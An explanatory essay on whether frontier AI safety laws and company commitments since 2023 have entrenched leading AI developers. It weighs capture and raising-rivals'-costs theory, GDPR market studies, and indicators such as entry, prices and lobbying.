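# Have Frontier AI Safety Rules Entrenched the Leading Developers? The Evidence Since 2023

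## What does the entrenchment claim say, and which rules is it about?

Frontier AI safety rules are laws and company commitments that apply to developers of the most capable AI models. Under these rules, developers are supposed to check whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, and to publish how they manage the danger. The entrenchment claim is that these rules protect the leading companies, because compliance takes money and staff that a rich developer can spare and a newcomer may not have. Critics have made this claim since 2023 and were still making it in the autumn of 2026.

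The entrenchment claim goes back to a Senate subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, half a year after the launch of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, suggested that the government license and test models above some threshold of capability. According to the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, when Senator John Kennedy asked for specifics, Altman first proposed a federal licensing body for the most capable systems, with the power to revoke a developer's license. He also anticipated the entrenchment objection, saying that startups and open-source projects should face lighter rules and that Congress should avoid a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't."

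Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying at the same Senate hearing, then called this danger regulatory capture, meaning rules so burdensome that only the big players can comply. He still favored strong rules, including an agency and a safety review before release, so this early version of the claim was a warning about how to write them.

Others used the entrenchment claim to argue against writing the rules. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*, reported on a podcast in which Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said, "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel." He said their lobbying aimed to shut out open-source AI as well as startups. SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed an interview from that October in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng made the same accusation, saying that some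 large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction."

The strong version of the entrenchment claim is that leading developers seek rules in order to exclude rivals. The weak version is that the rules exclude rivals whatever anyone intended. Andreessen draws an analogy to Prohibition, which had the support of Baptists, who sincerely thought alcohol was ruining the country, and of bootleggers, who stood to get rich from a ban. The bootleggers correspond to the strong version, while the Baptists leave room for the weak one. An undated a16z essay does not separate the two versions, and describes both idealists who think they are protecting the public and opportunists who know they are protecting market share. The strong version requires evidence of motive, but the weak one requires only evidence of effect and could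 be true even if everyone at every lab meant well. Evidence of motive would not establish the effect, because a company can want to exclude its rivals and fail.

Many of the accusers have something at stake. Andreessen's firm funds startups, and Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, a leading developer. Fortune (2023) made the same point in September 2023 about venture capitalists who mocked AI regulation from a conference stage. But self-interest doesn't explain every accusation. Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). Noah (2026) makes a version of the claim from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, which calls for regulation but objects to letting those two companies design it.

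### Capture, entrenchment and concentration

People in this debate often use "regulatory capture", "entrenchment" and "concentration" interchangeably. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to serve its own interests over the public's. Entrenchment is a lasting gain in the position of incumbents that would not have occurred without the rule. The incumbents here are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, which had leading models in mid-2023. Concentration means that a few firms hold much of a market or capability, whatever the cause.

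Although each can occur alone, the critics usually have in mind a case where all three occur together. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, which in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline).

Capture can benefit a newcomer instead of entrenching the leading developers. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, describe how Cédric O, a former senior French official and a co-founder of Mistral, a French startup founded in 2023, pushed for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would exempt the company. If the EU had adopted such an exemption at the public's expense, it would have been capture without entrenchment.

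Rules can entrench developers without regulatory capture or a concentrated market. Suppose a legislature requires an audit costing $20 million over the objections of ten evenly matched developers, and an eleventh company drops its plan to enter because of the cost. The ten developers are then safer from competition than they would have been without the rule.

A few companies can dominate frontier AI even without safety rules. At the same 2023 hearing, when the United States had no frontier safety law, Altman said that few companies would be able to train true frontier models "just because of the resources required," according to GeekWire.

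### What influence can and cannot show

Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied how much influence the industry had while governments were still deciding what to do. They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and foundations, most of them American. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. They chose people by expertise, referral and convenience, so the counts below record what came up in the interviews and don't measure how common each practice is.

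Experts described industry influence through agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, through direct advocacy in 13 and through industry's hold on academic research in 10. Wei and colleagues also cite a count in which industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. Yet most interviewees did not think US policy was captured, and the majority feared weak regulation or none, the opposite of the barrier that Andreessen described. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two were doubtful. One thought developers had too little commercial success to bother with regulatory moats. The other said the idea of a regulatory barrier "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs."

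The first of those reasons no longer holds, since the leading developers now have very large businesses to protect. The second is a claim about relative size, which can be checked against actual compliance costs. A former congressional staffer came closest to the entrenchment claim, suggesting that large companies may want their existing practices written into law because they would then have little new to pay for, while competitors would have to meet the same standard. All of this evidence predates every binding rule discussed here, so it is good evidence about lobbying and about what informed people feared in early 2024, but not about the rules' effects.

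Wei and colleagues do not equate influence with capture, because regulators need the industry's expertise and some of what companies ask for is good policy. Entrenchment is even harder to establish. It requires evidence that lobbying changed the text, that the changed text costs rivals more than it costs the leaders, and that rivals are worse off than they would have been with no rule. Lobbying can just as easily work against entrenchment. An early version of New York's bill required independent audits, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was removed before the bill was signed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. That is influence, and perhaps capture, but it removed a cost that a growing newcomer would eventually have had to pay too.

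### The rules at issue

No rule adopted since 2023 in the EU or the American states creates the licensing agency that Altman described. Fortune (2025) judged his May 2025 testimony "worlds away" from that earlier call. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already did became law.

The table sets out the main rules as they stood on December 5, 2026. Several depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The thresholds and duties come mostly from CSIS and, for California and New York, from Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the Illinois penalties come from another law firm, Latham & Watkins. The European fines come from Article 101 of the AI Act,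 and the dates from Articles 111 and 113.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Largest penalty | Start and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks, including the Seoul commitments | Each company sets its own | Assess severe risks, set limits, publish the framework | None | Anthropic's policy dates from 2023, the Seoul commitments from May 2024; voluntary |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; regulators can designate smaller models | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model; also technical documentation and a copyright policy | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026; models already on the market have until August 2, 2027 |
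| California SB 1047 | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training compute; also some costly fine-tuned models | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, independent audits; customer checks by computing clusters | 30% of the cost of the model's training compute, for a repeat violation | Never: Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million, affiliates included | Publish and follow a safety framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | In force and enforceable since January 1, 2026 |
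| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in SB 53, for models with a New York connection; exempts academic research at universities | As in SB 53 without whistleblower protection; incident reports within 72 hours; registration with the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed December 2025; starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier and large frontier developers, on the California model | As in SB 53, plus mandatory independent audits | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed July 2026; disclosure to the state and whistleblower duties start January 1, 2027, framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 |

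(CSIS gives January 2027 as the start of SB 53. The law took effect a year earlier.)

Of these laws, only the European one and California's bind anyone yet, and the European Commission has been able to fine model developers for just four months. Any entrenchment so far must therefore come from those two laws, from the voluntary frameworks, or from companies acting ahead of laws they expected. The voluntary frameworks in the first row are also less voluntary than they look, because California's attorney general can now sue a large developer that breaks its own published framework.

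The two laws in force apply to different sets of companies. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The European threshold covers all of them and has no revenue test, so a startup with a large enough model has the same core duties as Google. In California, a developer with revenue below $500 million is exempt from the safety framework requirement, but it must still publish a transparency report for each frontier model and report serious incidents. If such rules unintentionally shut out newcomers, this is more likely to happen in Europe.

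New York's rule is the closest to a license. From January, a large developer may operate a frontier model there only if it has a current filing with the Department of Financial Services and has paid its share of the program's costs. But the developer has to give only names, owners and contacts in the filing, not proof of safety, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. None of the rules in the table requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, whereas the airline board could keep a carrier out of the market.

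Federal action could override or strike down any of the state laws. In December 2025 a presidential order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state law. A presidential order can't repeal a state statute, and Congress had passed no preemption law as of June 2026, when the CSIS survey ends.

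Stronger proposals returned in 2026. In October, Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill that would let the government block a model's release if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing over $1 billion in damage. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) quotes those terms from Politico and calls the bill "a bad joke." A power to block releases is much closer to what critics attacked in 2023 than any rule now in force, so evidence that today's disclosure rules don't harm newcomers would not show that such a power is also harmless to them.

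## How could a safety rule protect developers who are already ahead?

Economists developed most of the reasoning behind the entrenchment claim by studying the regulation of trucking, oil and banking, decades before frontier AI models existed. The usual starting point is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation and benefits from it. He acknowledged that some rules hurt the industry they govern, but treated them as exceptions.

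Stigler asked why a powerful industry would want rules when it could ask for money. US quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, and half that sum in cash would have suited the refiners just as well. But they would have had to share the cash with everyone who built a new refinery, while a barrier to entry keeps the gain among existing firms. Stigler hypothesized more generally that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and that regulation will often slow the growth of new firms too.

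The paper's main statistical test examines truck weight limits, which every American state had by the early 1930s. The limits served a public purpose, because heavy trucks damage roads, but trucks were also taking business from the railroads, mostly on short hauls. Stigler found that limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where highways were better, and where the average rail haul was longer, so that railroads had less to fear from trucks. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel ones. So the railroads' interests seem to have shaped a rule that also protected the roads, which no one could have learned from its stated purpose.

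Later readers have found Stigler's theory too sweeping. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the theory's first weakness and gives Stigler's most famous line as the main example. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman accepts Stigler's insight but doesn't treat it as absolute. In his view, a rule may be good for health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. Peltzman's version is more useful for AI because it doesn't require anyone to show that the safety argument for a rule is a sham.

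In 1976 Bruce Yandle joined a White House council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle recalled that industry representatives sometimes worried that the economists would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. In Yandle's story, the bootleggers and the Baptists both wanted bars and liquor stores closed on Sundays. Regulators were content as well, because a simple, uniform rule is easy to administer, but such a rule also costs a small firm as much as a large one.

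The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance to public regulation, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, in which moral campaigners and self-interested businesses support the same rule. It accepts that many advocates are sincere but argues that the result is the same as if industry had lobbied for the rules directly. It also argues that incumbents are already politically organized, while founders who have not yet entered the market have no lobbyists. This could plausibly explain how a bad rule passes, but R Street gives no example of an AI rule that has protected incumbents.

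In the abstract of *AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025), which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, meaning that powerful organizations use regulations "to unjustly enrich themselves." *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, cites Metcalf on why high-tech industries are especially susceptible: they innovate quickly, they know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All of this is true of frontier AI, but it shows only that capture would be easy. Metcalf's definition also requires someone to exert power, so it leaves out the weak version of the entrenchment claim, in which a rule shuts out newcomers unintentionally.

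### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule also raises its competitors' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models an industry with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. If the competitors' costs go up, they produce less and the price rises, so the dominant firm can charge more or sell more. It gains as long as the price rises by more than its own average cost does. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require large cash reserves or a period of losses, and it can be profitable even if the rivals stay in business.

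How far the price rises depends on the market. Let σ be the dominant firm's market share, ε the elasticity of demand (how sharply buyers cut back when the price rises) and η the elasticity of the rivals' supply. If the rivals' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, goes up by m, and the dominant firm holds its output steady, the price rises by

m ÷ (1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × η)).

If a dominant firm has 60 percent of the market, ε = 1 and η = 2, a rule that adds $1 to its rivals' marginal cost raises the price by about 44 cents. The dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than that to its own average cost, and loses if it adds more.

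This mechanism fits frontier safety rules badly, because the cost of most of their duties doesn't depend on how much a developer sells. Writing a safety framework or testing a model for biological risks costs about the same whether a million people use the model or a hundred million. (Monitoring for misuse is an exception, since its cost grows with traffic.) These fixed costs don't change what a rival spends to answer one more query, so they give a rival that stays in the market little reason to raise its price. Salop and Scheffman noted that higher average costs can drive some firms out and deter others from entering, but the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, as Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs*. For frontier AI, the main question is therefore whether a rule keeps any developer out of the market.

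### When does a fixed cost keep a newcomer out?

Let V be the profit a newcomer expects to make once it is in the market, K the cost of getting in, and F the cost of complying with the rule. Without the rule, the newcomer enters if V > K, but with it, only if V > K + F. The rule therefore keeps out only companies for which V is more than K but no more than K + F.

Suppose it costs $1 billion to reach the frontier, and 20 companies are considering it, with expected profits before that cost spread evenly between zero and $2 billion. Without a rule, ten of them enter. A rule that costs $20 million would deter only companies with expected profits between $1 billion and $1.02 billion. On average, 0.2 companies fall in that range, so there is about a one-in-five chance that the rule deters anyone. A rule that costs $500 million would deter five of the ten. The effect therefore depends heavily on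 the rule's cost relative to the cost of reaching the frontier, and on how many companies would only just have found it worthwhile to enter.

An incumbent gains from the rule only if p × L > F*, where p is the chance that the rule deters a newcomer, L is the profit the incumbent would lose to that newcomer, and F* is the incumbent's own compliance cost. If p is one in five and F* is $20 million, the newcomer would have to threaten more than $100 million of that incumbent's profit. If there are four incumbents and each pays $20 million, the newcomer would have to threaten more than $400 million of their combined profit before they gained as a group. A newcomer that expects to earn $1 billion could plausibly do so, especially as competition also pushes down the incumbents' prices. But the incumbents' gain is far from guaranteed, and an incumbent might reasonably prefer to have no rule.

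The table shows one newcomer and one incumbent in several cases. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars. Entry costs 1,000, compliance costs 20, and the newcomer would take 150 of the incumbent's profit.

| Case | Newcomer's profit after all costs | Does it enter? | Incumbent's gain or loss from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule; newcomer expects 1,015 | +15 | Yes | None |
| Both must pay for compliance | −5 | No | +130 |
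| Both must comply, but the incumbent already does the work | −5 | No | +150 |
| Both must pay; newcomer expects 1,200 | +180 | Yes | −20 |
| Newcomer is exempt; expects 1,015 | +15 | Yes | −20 |

The weak version of the entrenchment claim concerns only the rule's effect, so whether it is true depends on the newcomer's condition. The incumbent's condition bears on the strong version, because it determines whether a self-interested developer would have reason to want the rule. The newcomer's condition can hold when the incumbent's does not. If the newcomer threatened only $10 million of the incumbent's profit, a rule that cost each of them $20 million could keep the newcomer out and still leave the incumbent worse off.

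The last row shows how an exemption reverses the burden. The newcomer decides as if there were no rule, while the incumbent pays to comply and gets no protection. Stigler expected small firms to get better terms from regulation because they have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 percent. California's revenue test of $500 million also favors smaller firms.

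An exemption based on size postpones the cost for a newcomer that expects to grow, but doesn't remove it. If the newcomer in the table expected to pay the $20 million in three years and discounted future money at 20 percent a year, the cost would be equivalent to $11.6 million today. That is less than its $15 million margin, so it would enter. When the cost came due, it would also be able to pay out of revenue instead of its investors' money. The exemption only helps newcomers that qualify for it, though. California counts affiliates' revenue, so a newcomer that belongs to a rich group gets no relief, and the European rules for the most capable models have no revenue test.

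### Delay, liability, borrowed standards and uncertainty

Compliance can also delay a model's release, which lowers V instead of raising F. Suppose a model earns its profit evenly over the 12 months before better models replace it. A three-month wait then costs a quarter of that profit. A newcomer that expected $1.3 billion would now expect $975 million, which is less than the $1 billion it costs to enter, so it would stay out even if the paperwork were free. The incumbent loses three months too, but it still has an older model to sell. Stigler cites an estimate that federal reviews, including the delay they caused, made natural gas sold across state lines 5 to 6 percent more expensive than gas sold within a state. The EU and US state rules at issue here don't make a developer wait for approval, as licensing would, so any delay they cause comes from the time that testing and documentation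 take.

Liability lowers a developer's expected profit by the chance of a penalty times its size, so the way a law sets penalties determines who has more to fear. The maximum European fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the flat sum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A startup with a turnover of €50 million could in principle lose 30 percent of it, while Google could lose no more than 3 percent, though a regulator can fine a small company far less than the maximum. Lawsuits for damages can give rich companies more to fear, because they can pay a very large award, whereas a startup can't lose more than it owns.

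A rule can also require everyone to do what the leaders already do. Yandle found an early case in Magna Carta, which required all cloth woven in the realm to match the dimensions of the London weavers' cloth, so the Londoners had nothing to change. Salop and Scheffman make the same point about product standards, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. In the incumbent's condition, F* falls to about zero, so the incumbent benefits from any chance of deterring a newcomer. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had this kind of rule in mind, and the obvious candidates are the modest state laws that CSIS describes, which mirror existing company practice.

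How much such a standard burdens a newcomer depends on what it requires. If developers must publish their own safety frameworks, they largely decide what goes in them, and a newcomer can borrow from what the leaders have published. A duty to run a particular test on equipment that only the leaders have would be more like the London cloth. Yandle also observed that when technology changes, businesses can be hampered by the rules that once protected them. AI technology changes quickly, so this kind of protection is less likely to last long enough to count as entrenchment.

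Legal uncertainty makes the compliance cost F hard to predict. Imagine a rule that will cost either $5 million or $35 million, with even odds. The average is $20 million, so a newcomer with a margin of $30 million should enter. But if its investors insist that it be able to survive the worse outcome, it will stay out. An incumbent with many products and large reserves can absorb the worse outcome, so it can decide based on the average. Uncertainty may also lead customers to choose a well-known supplier, because they don't want to find out in court whether an unknown one complied.

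### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is the best-studied recent test of this reasoning in the technology industry. The EU passed it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. It restricts how companies collect and share personal data, applies to foreign companies that target EU residents, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of global revenue.

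In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside vendors that websites use to sell advertising, measure their audience or host videos. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, posing as a visitor from France, and recorded which vendors each site's page contacted. In the first scan, during the two days before GDPR enforcement began, the average site used 14.5 vendors. A week after enforcement began, it used about 15 percent fewer, and three-quarters of that drop came in the first few days.

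Websites mostly kept the big vendors and dropped the small ones. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares and runs from near zero to 10,000 for a monopoly. It rose 17 percent for the market as a whole, from 146 to 171, and from 348 to 436 in advertising. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. Concentration fell a little when Google and Facebook were excluded. The increase didn't depend on whether a site asked visitors for consent, so the websites' own choices seem to explain it. This looks like the customer effect, in which a website that could itself be fined has reason to stay with a supplier it trusts to comply, or simply to keep its best one.

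Then most of the effect went away. By the end of 2018, vendor use was back where it had started and overall concentration was only 0.6 percent above its starting level. Advertising, which regulators had watched most closely, remained 6.3 percent more concentrated. The study can't quite show that the law's effect on competition lasted only about half a year, because it has no control group. The GDPR also changed how foreign websites behaved, so they couldn't serve as one. Vendor use had grown by about 6 percent in the year before the deadline, so ordinary growth could have hidden part of a lasting fall. Enforcement was also weak, and regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Websites may have brought vendors back because sites that never dropped them hadn't been penalized. The sudden change in the first week is much stronger evidence about the law's effect than the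 recovery.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied market entry directly in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, using 4.1 million apps that were in Google's Play Store at some point between July 2016 and October 2019. In their model, which is close to the one above, a developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of development. The GDPR raised that cost and cut revenue by making targeted advertising harder. Developers of existing apps already know what those apps earn, so weak apps should leave the market when the law takes effect. New launches can start to fall earlier, as soon as developers expect the law.

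Janßen and colleagues found that more than a third of available apps disappeared when the EU's data protection law took effect, and entry of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. Launches of apps that went on to succeed fell by more than 40 percent, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, an NBER summary of the study. From their model, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 percent and total app usage by 30.6 percent. The drop in usage also means less revenue for app producers as a group, and the study doesn't show that the developers who stayed made a net gain.

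It may not show that the GDPR drove apps out of the Play Store, either. Kollnig and Binns (2022) pointed out in *Response* that Google was removing apps without a privacy policy at the time, and had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Europe also accounted for less than 18 percent of the store's revenue, a small share to explain the loss of a third of its apps.

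The GDPR also applied to Apple's App Store, but nothing similar happened there. The number of apps held steady between the first and second quarters of 2018, then fell from 2.03 million to 1.96 million in the third, continuing a decline that had begun in 2016. If the GDPR alone had eliminated a third of Google's apps, it should have had some visible effect on Apple's store too. This is the clearest counterexample here to the idea that a costly rule must reduce the number of products in a market, although it concerns privacy instead of safety. The figures also count only the apps on sale, and that total could stay level even if fewer new apps arrived and fewer old ones left.

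A survey of 650 German app developers that Janßen and colleagues ran in October 2019 suggests that the GDPR had some effect, which Kollnig and Binns don't deny. One in seven developers had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Administrative burden was the most common complaint, at 85 percent, while 36 percent said they didn't know the details of the law. One developer had withdrawn several small apps because the legal situation was unclear. Google's cleanup can't explain these answers. The law deterred some developers, though probably far too few to halve entry. The survey left out developers who had quit, so it may understate the effect.

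Critics of safety rules most naturally cite drug regulation, since the government won't let a company sell a new drug until it has shown that the drug is safe and effective. According to Conversable Economist, Peltzman argues that large, established firms can handle the cost of proving this far better than small innovators, and that the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 similarly led many smaller banks to exit. Both sets of rules were meant to improve safety, so they are closer in purpose to frontier AI rules than the GDPR is. But because drug companies need permission before they can sell a new drug, their experience is relevant mainly to proposals to license AI models or block their release.

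### What carries over to frontier AI

The biggest difference between apps and frontier AI is the cost of entry. A small app might cost $50,000 to build, so a rule that costs $20,000 raises the cost of entry by 40 percent. For a billion-dollar training run, 40 percent would be $400 million. Unless frontier rules cost about that much, the fall in app launches is a poor guide to how many frontier developers will stay away. The comparison is less reassuring for developers of cheaper models. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is fixed while the price of computing keeps falling, so the same duties will apply to cheaper and cheaper models. Compliance will then make up a growing share of the cost of entry, unless regulators raise the threshold.

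The GDPR also took away part of what the companies it covered were selling. In the German survey, 38 percent of the developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue under the new law. A rule that requires an AI developer to publish a safety framework doesn't restrict what it can sell. But a rule that blocked a model's release, as Anthropic's draft bill would allow, could eliminate the expected profit from that model, which might be all the profit a newcomer with only one model expected.

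The preference for big suppliers probably does carry over to AI. A bank that builds a service on another company's model has the same reason the websites had to pick a supplier whose lawyers it trusts. The preference should be weaker, since the EU's duties for the most capable models fall on the developer and not on the bank. An established developer could still benefit from it without lobbying, and the effect would be hard to see in compliance cost figures.

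Enforcement of AI safety rules may also be slow. Regulators took two and a half years to fine anyone for the website practices that Johnson and colleagues studied, and by then the industry had settled on its own idea of compliance. The European Commission's power to fine is still so new that frontier developers have had to act without knowing how strictly it will interpret the law.

The statistics are the part of the GDPR comparison that applies least well to frontier AI. Before the GDPR, developers added about 200,000 new apps to the Play Store every quarter, so a fall by half was obvious, even if its cause was unclear. Only a handful of companies attempt a frontier model in any year, so comparing entry rates before and after a rule would not reliably show whether it had deterred one of them.

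## What would count as evidence that rules have entrenched incumbents?

Counts of entrants can be evidence of entrenchment. Prices, launch dates and the sizes of training runs can help too, but each has more than one possible cause. The frontier here means the models within about a year of the best public model on a broad measure of capability, and an entrant is a developer that reached it after mid-2023.

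The table compares the evidence to expect if the rules entrench incumbents with the evidence to expect if they don't. The last column lists other possible causes of the first kind of evidence.

| Indicator | If rules entrench incumbents | If they don't | Other causes of the first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry and exit | Fewer developers reach the frontier, or more leave it, than without the rules | Entry and exit follow the supply of money, chips and staff | Costlier training runs, a fall in investment, mergers |
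| Entrants' lag behind the leader | Grows, most of all for developers with the heaviest duties | Holds steady or shrinks | Leaders' larger computing budgets, secrecy about methods, export controls on chips |
| Turnover in the lead | Only incumbents ever hold it | Entrants sometimes take it | Advantages of scale, or too little time for anyone to catch up |
| Market shares | Incumbents gain more where the rules apply than elsewhere | Shares move alike in both places | Better models, well-known brands, bundling with other software |
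| Prices | Incumbents keep a growing share of the price as profit | Prices fall about as fast as costs | Strong demand, a shortage of chips |
| Launches withheld from regulated places | Entrants withhold or delay more models than incumbents do | Both launch everywhere at about the same time | Privacy, copyright or competition law; a shortage of computing capacity |
| Training runs just below a threshold | Entrants' runs cluster there once the rule applies | Runs spread smoothly across the threshold | More efficient training, or budgets that happen to end there |
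| Compliance cost as a share of entry cost | Large enough to change a newcomer's decision | Too small to matter | Inflated estimates, or work the developer would have done anyway |
| Incumbents' lobbying | They back duties that weigh more on rivals, and oppose exemptions for small firms | Their positions don't depend on the effect on rivals | Sincere concern about safety, public relations, fear of a harsher rule |

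### How to read the indicators

A new entrant is evidence against the entrenchment claim but doesn't refute it, because the rules may have deterred another company that nobody has heard of. Counting entrants also depends on an arbitrary cutoff that includes a developer 11 months behind the leader but excludes one 13 months behind. Measuring how far each developer lags avoids the cutoff, but it captures only capability, and a developer could catch up technically and still sell very little.

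A change in the lead would be evidence against entrenchment only if a new entrant took the lead. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep overtaking one another, they are clearly competing, but a rule could still protect all three from outsiders.

Market shares depend on what one counts. *Before and after GDPR* (2021), a study of the companies that track users inside mobile apps, compared concentration in 2017 and 2020 using two versions of the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, on a scale from 0 to 1. The index rose from 0.112 to 0.115 when every app counted equally, but fell from 0.071 to 0.067 when popular apps counted for more. Both changes were tiny, and their direction depended on the weights. An AI developer's share of revenue could likewise rise while its share of users fell, so a gain for incumbents on only one measure is weak evidence of entrenchment.

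Prices can fall even when incumbents are entrenched, because better technology lowers costs. Suppose a developer charges $2 for a task that costs it $1, and a year later charges 40 cents for the same task, which now costs it 10 cents. The customer pays far less, but the developer keeps 75 percent of the price instead of 50 percent.

Withholding models from Europe suggests entrenchment only if entrants do it more often than incumbents. An incumbent that withholds a model leaves European customers to its rivals. Companies with few European customers may have the most reason to stay away. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of EU visitors dropped more vendors than those with many EU visitors or none. They conjecture that this was because GDPR fines depend on a company's global revenue. The AI Act's maximum fine also depends on worldwide turnover, so a foreign developer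 with a small European business could face a fine that is large relative to that business.

Compliance cost is the most direct indicator of how rules could keep entrants out, but even a large cost may not be the reason that few companies enter. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, estimate that disclosure and governance rules cost the median American public company 4.1 percent of its market value. Yet they find that rising regulatory costs explain only a small part of the decline in the number of public companies. The costs also affected private companies' decisions to go public more than public companies' decisions to go private, probably because public companies have already paid the upfront part. An AI rule with a large upfront cost could likewise deter entrants without driving anyone out, so a lack of exits wouldn't show that the rule was harmless.

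Companies also have reason to exaggerate their costs when they want relief from a rule. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) inferred costs from what companies did to avoid the rules. Its estimates were 10 to 70 percent lower than those in surveys and earlier studies, partly because its method subtracts any benefit that companies get from a rule.

Lobbying is the hardest indicator to interpret. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that anyone who alleges capture should show three things: a testable account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it and toward the industry, and deliberate industry action that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Evidence of motive can't replace any of these. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president to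 keep the new railroad regulator because it would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but it contains only a prediction by an interested observer. An AI executive's private remark about regulatory moats would be weak evidence for the same reason.

Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens rules that protect the public. So when incumbents oppose a bill, that is evidence against the strong version of the entrenchment claim, but not against capture.

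Older companies can gain from a regulator that nobody has captured. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, models a neutral regulator that must decide when it has learned enough about a new drug to approve it. The regulator knows more about companies that have submitted many products, so it approves their drugs sooner, even if their reputation for safety is below average. Carpenter concludes that the usual evidence for capture often fits other theories equally well. The weak version of the entrenchment claim doesn't require capture, however, and in this model start-ups still wait longer for approval. Like other evidence from drug approval, the model is relevant mainly to licensing proposals.

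### What would have happened without the rule?

Every indicator needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) shows how much this can matter. The study counted the trackers on publishers' websites from May 2017 to December 2019. The average rose from 16.6 before the GDPR to 22.8 after it in the treatment group, and from 9.3 to 19.4 in the control group. If the treatment group would otherwise have added as many trackers as the control group did, the law reduced the treatment group's average by about four. Without the control group, the law would appear to have increased tracking. The assumption that both groups would have added the same number is open to doubt, since they started so far apart.

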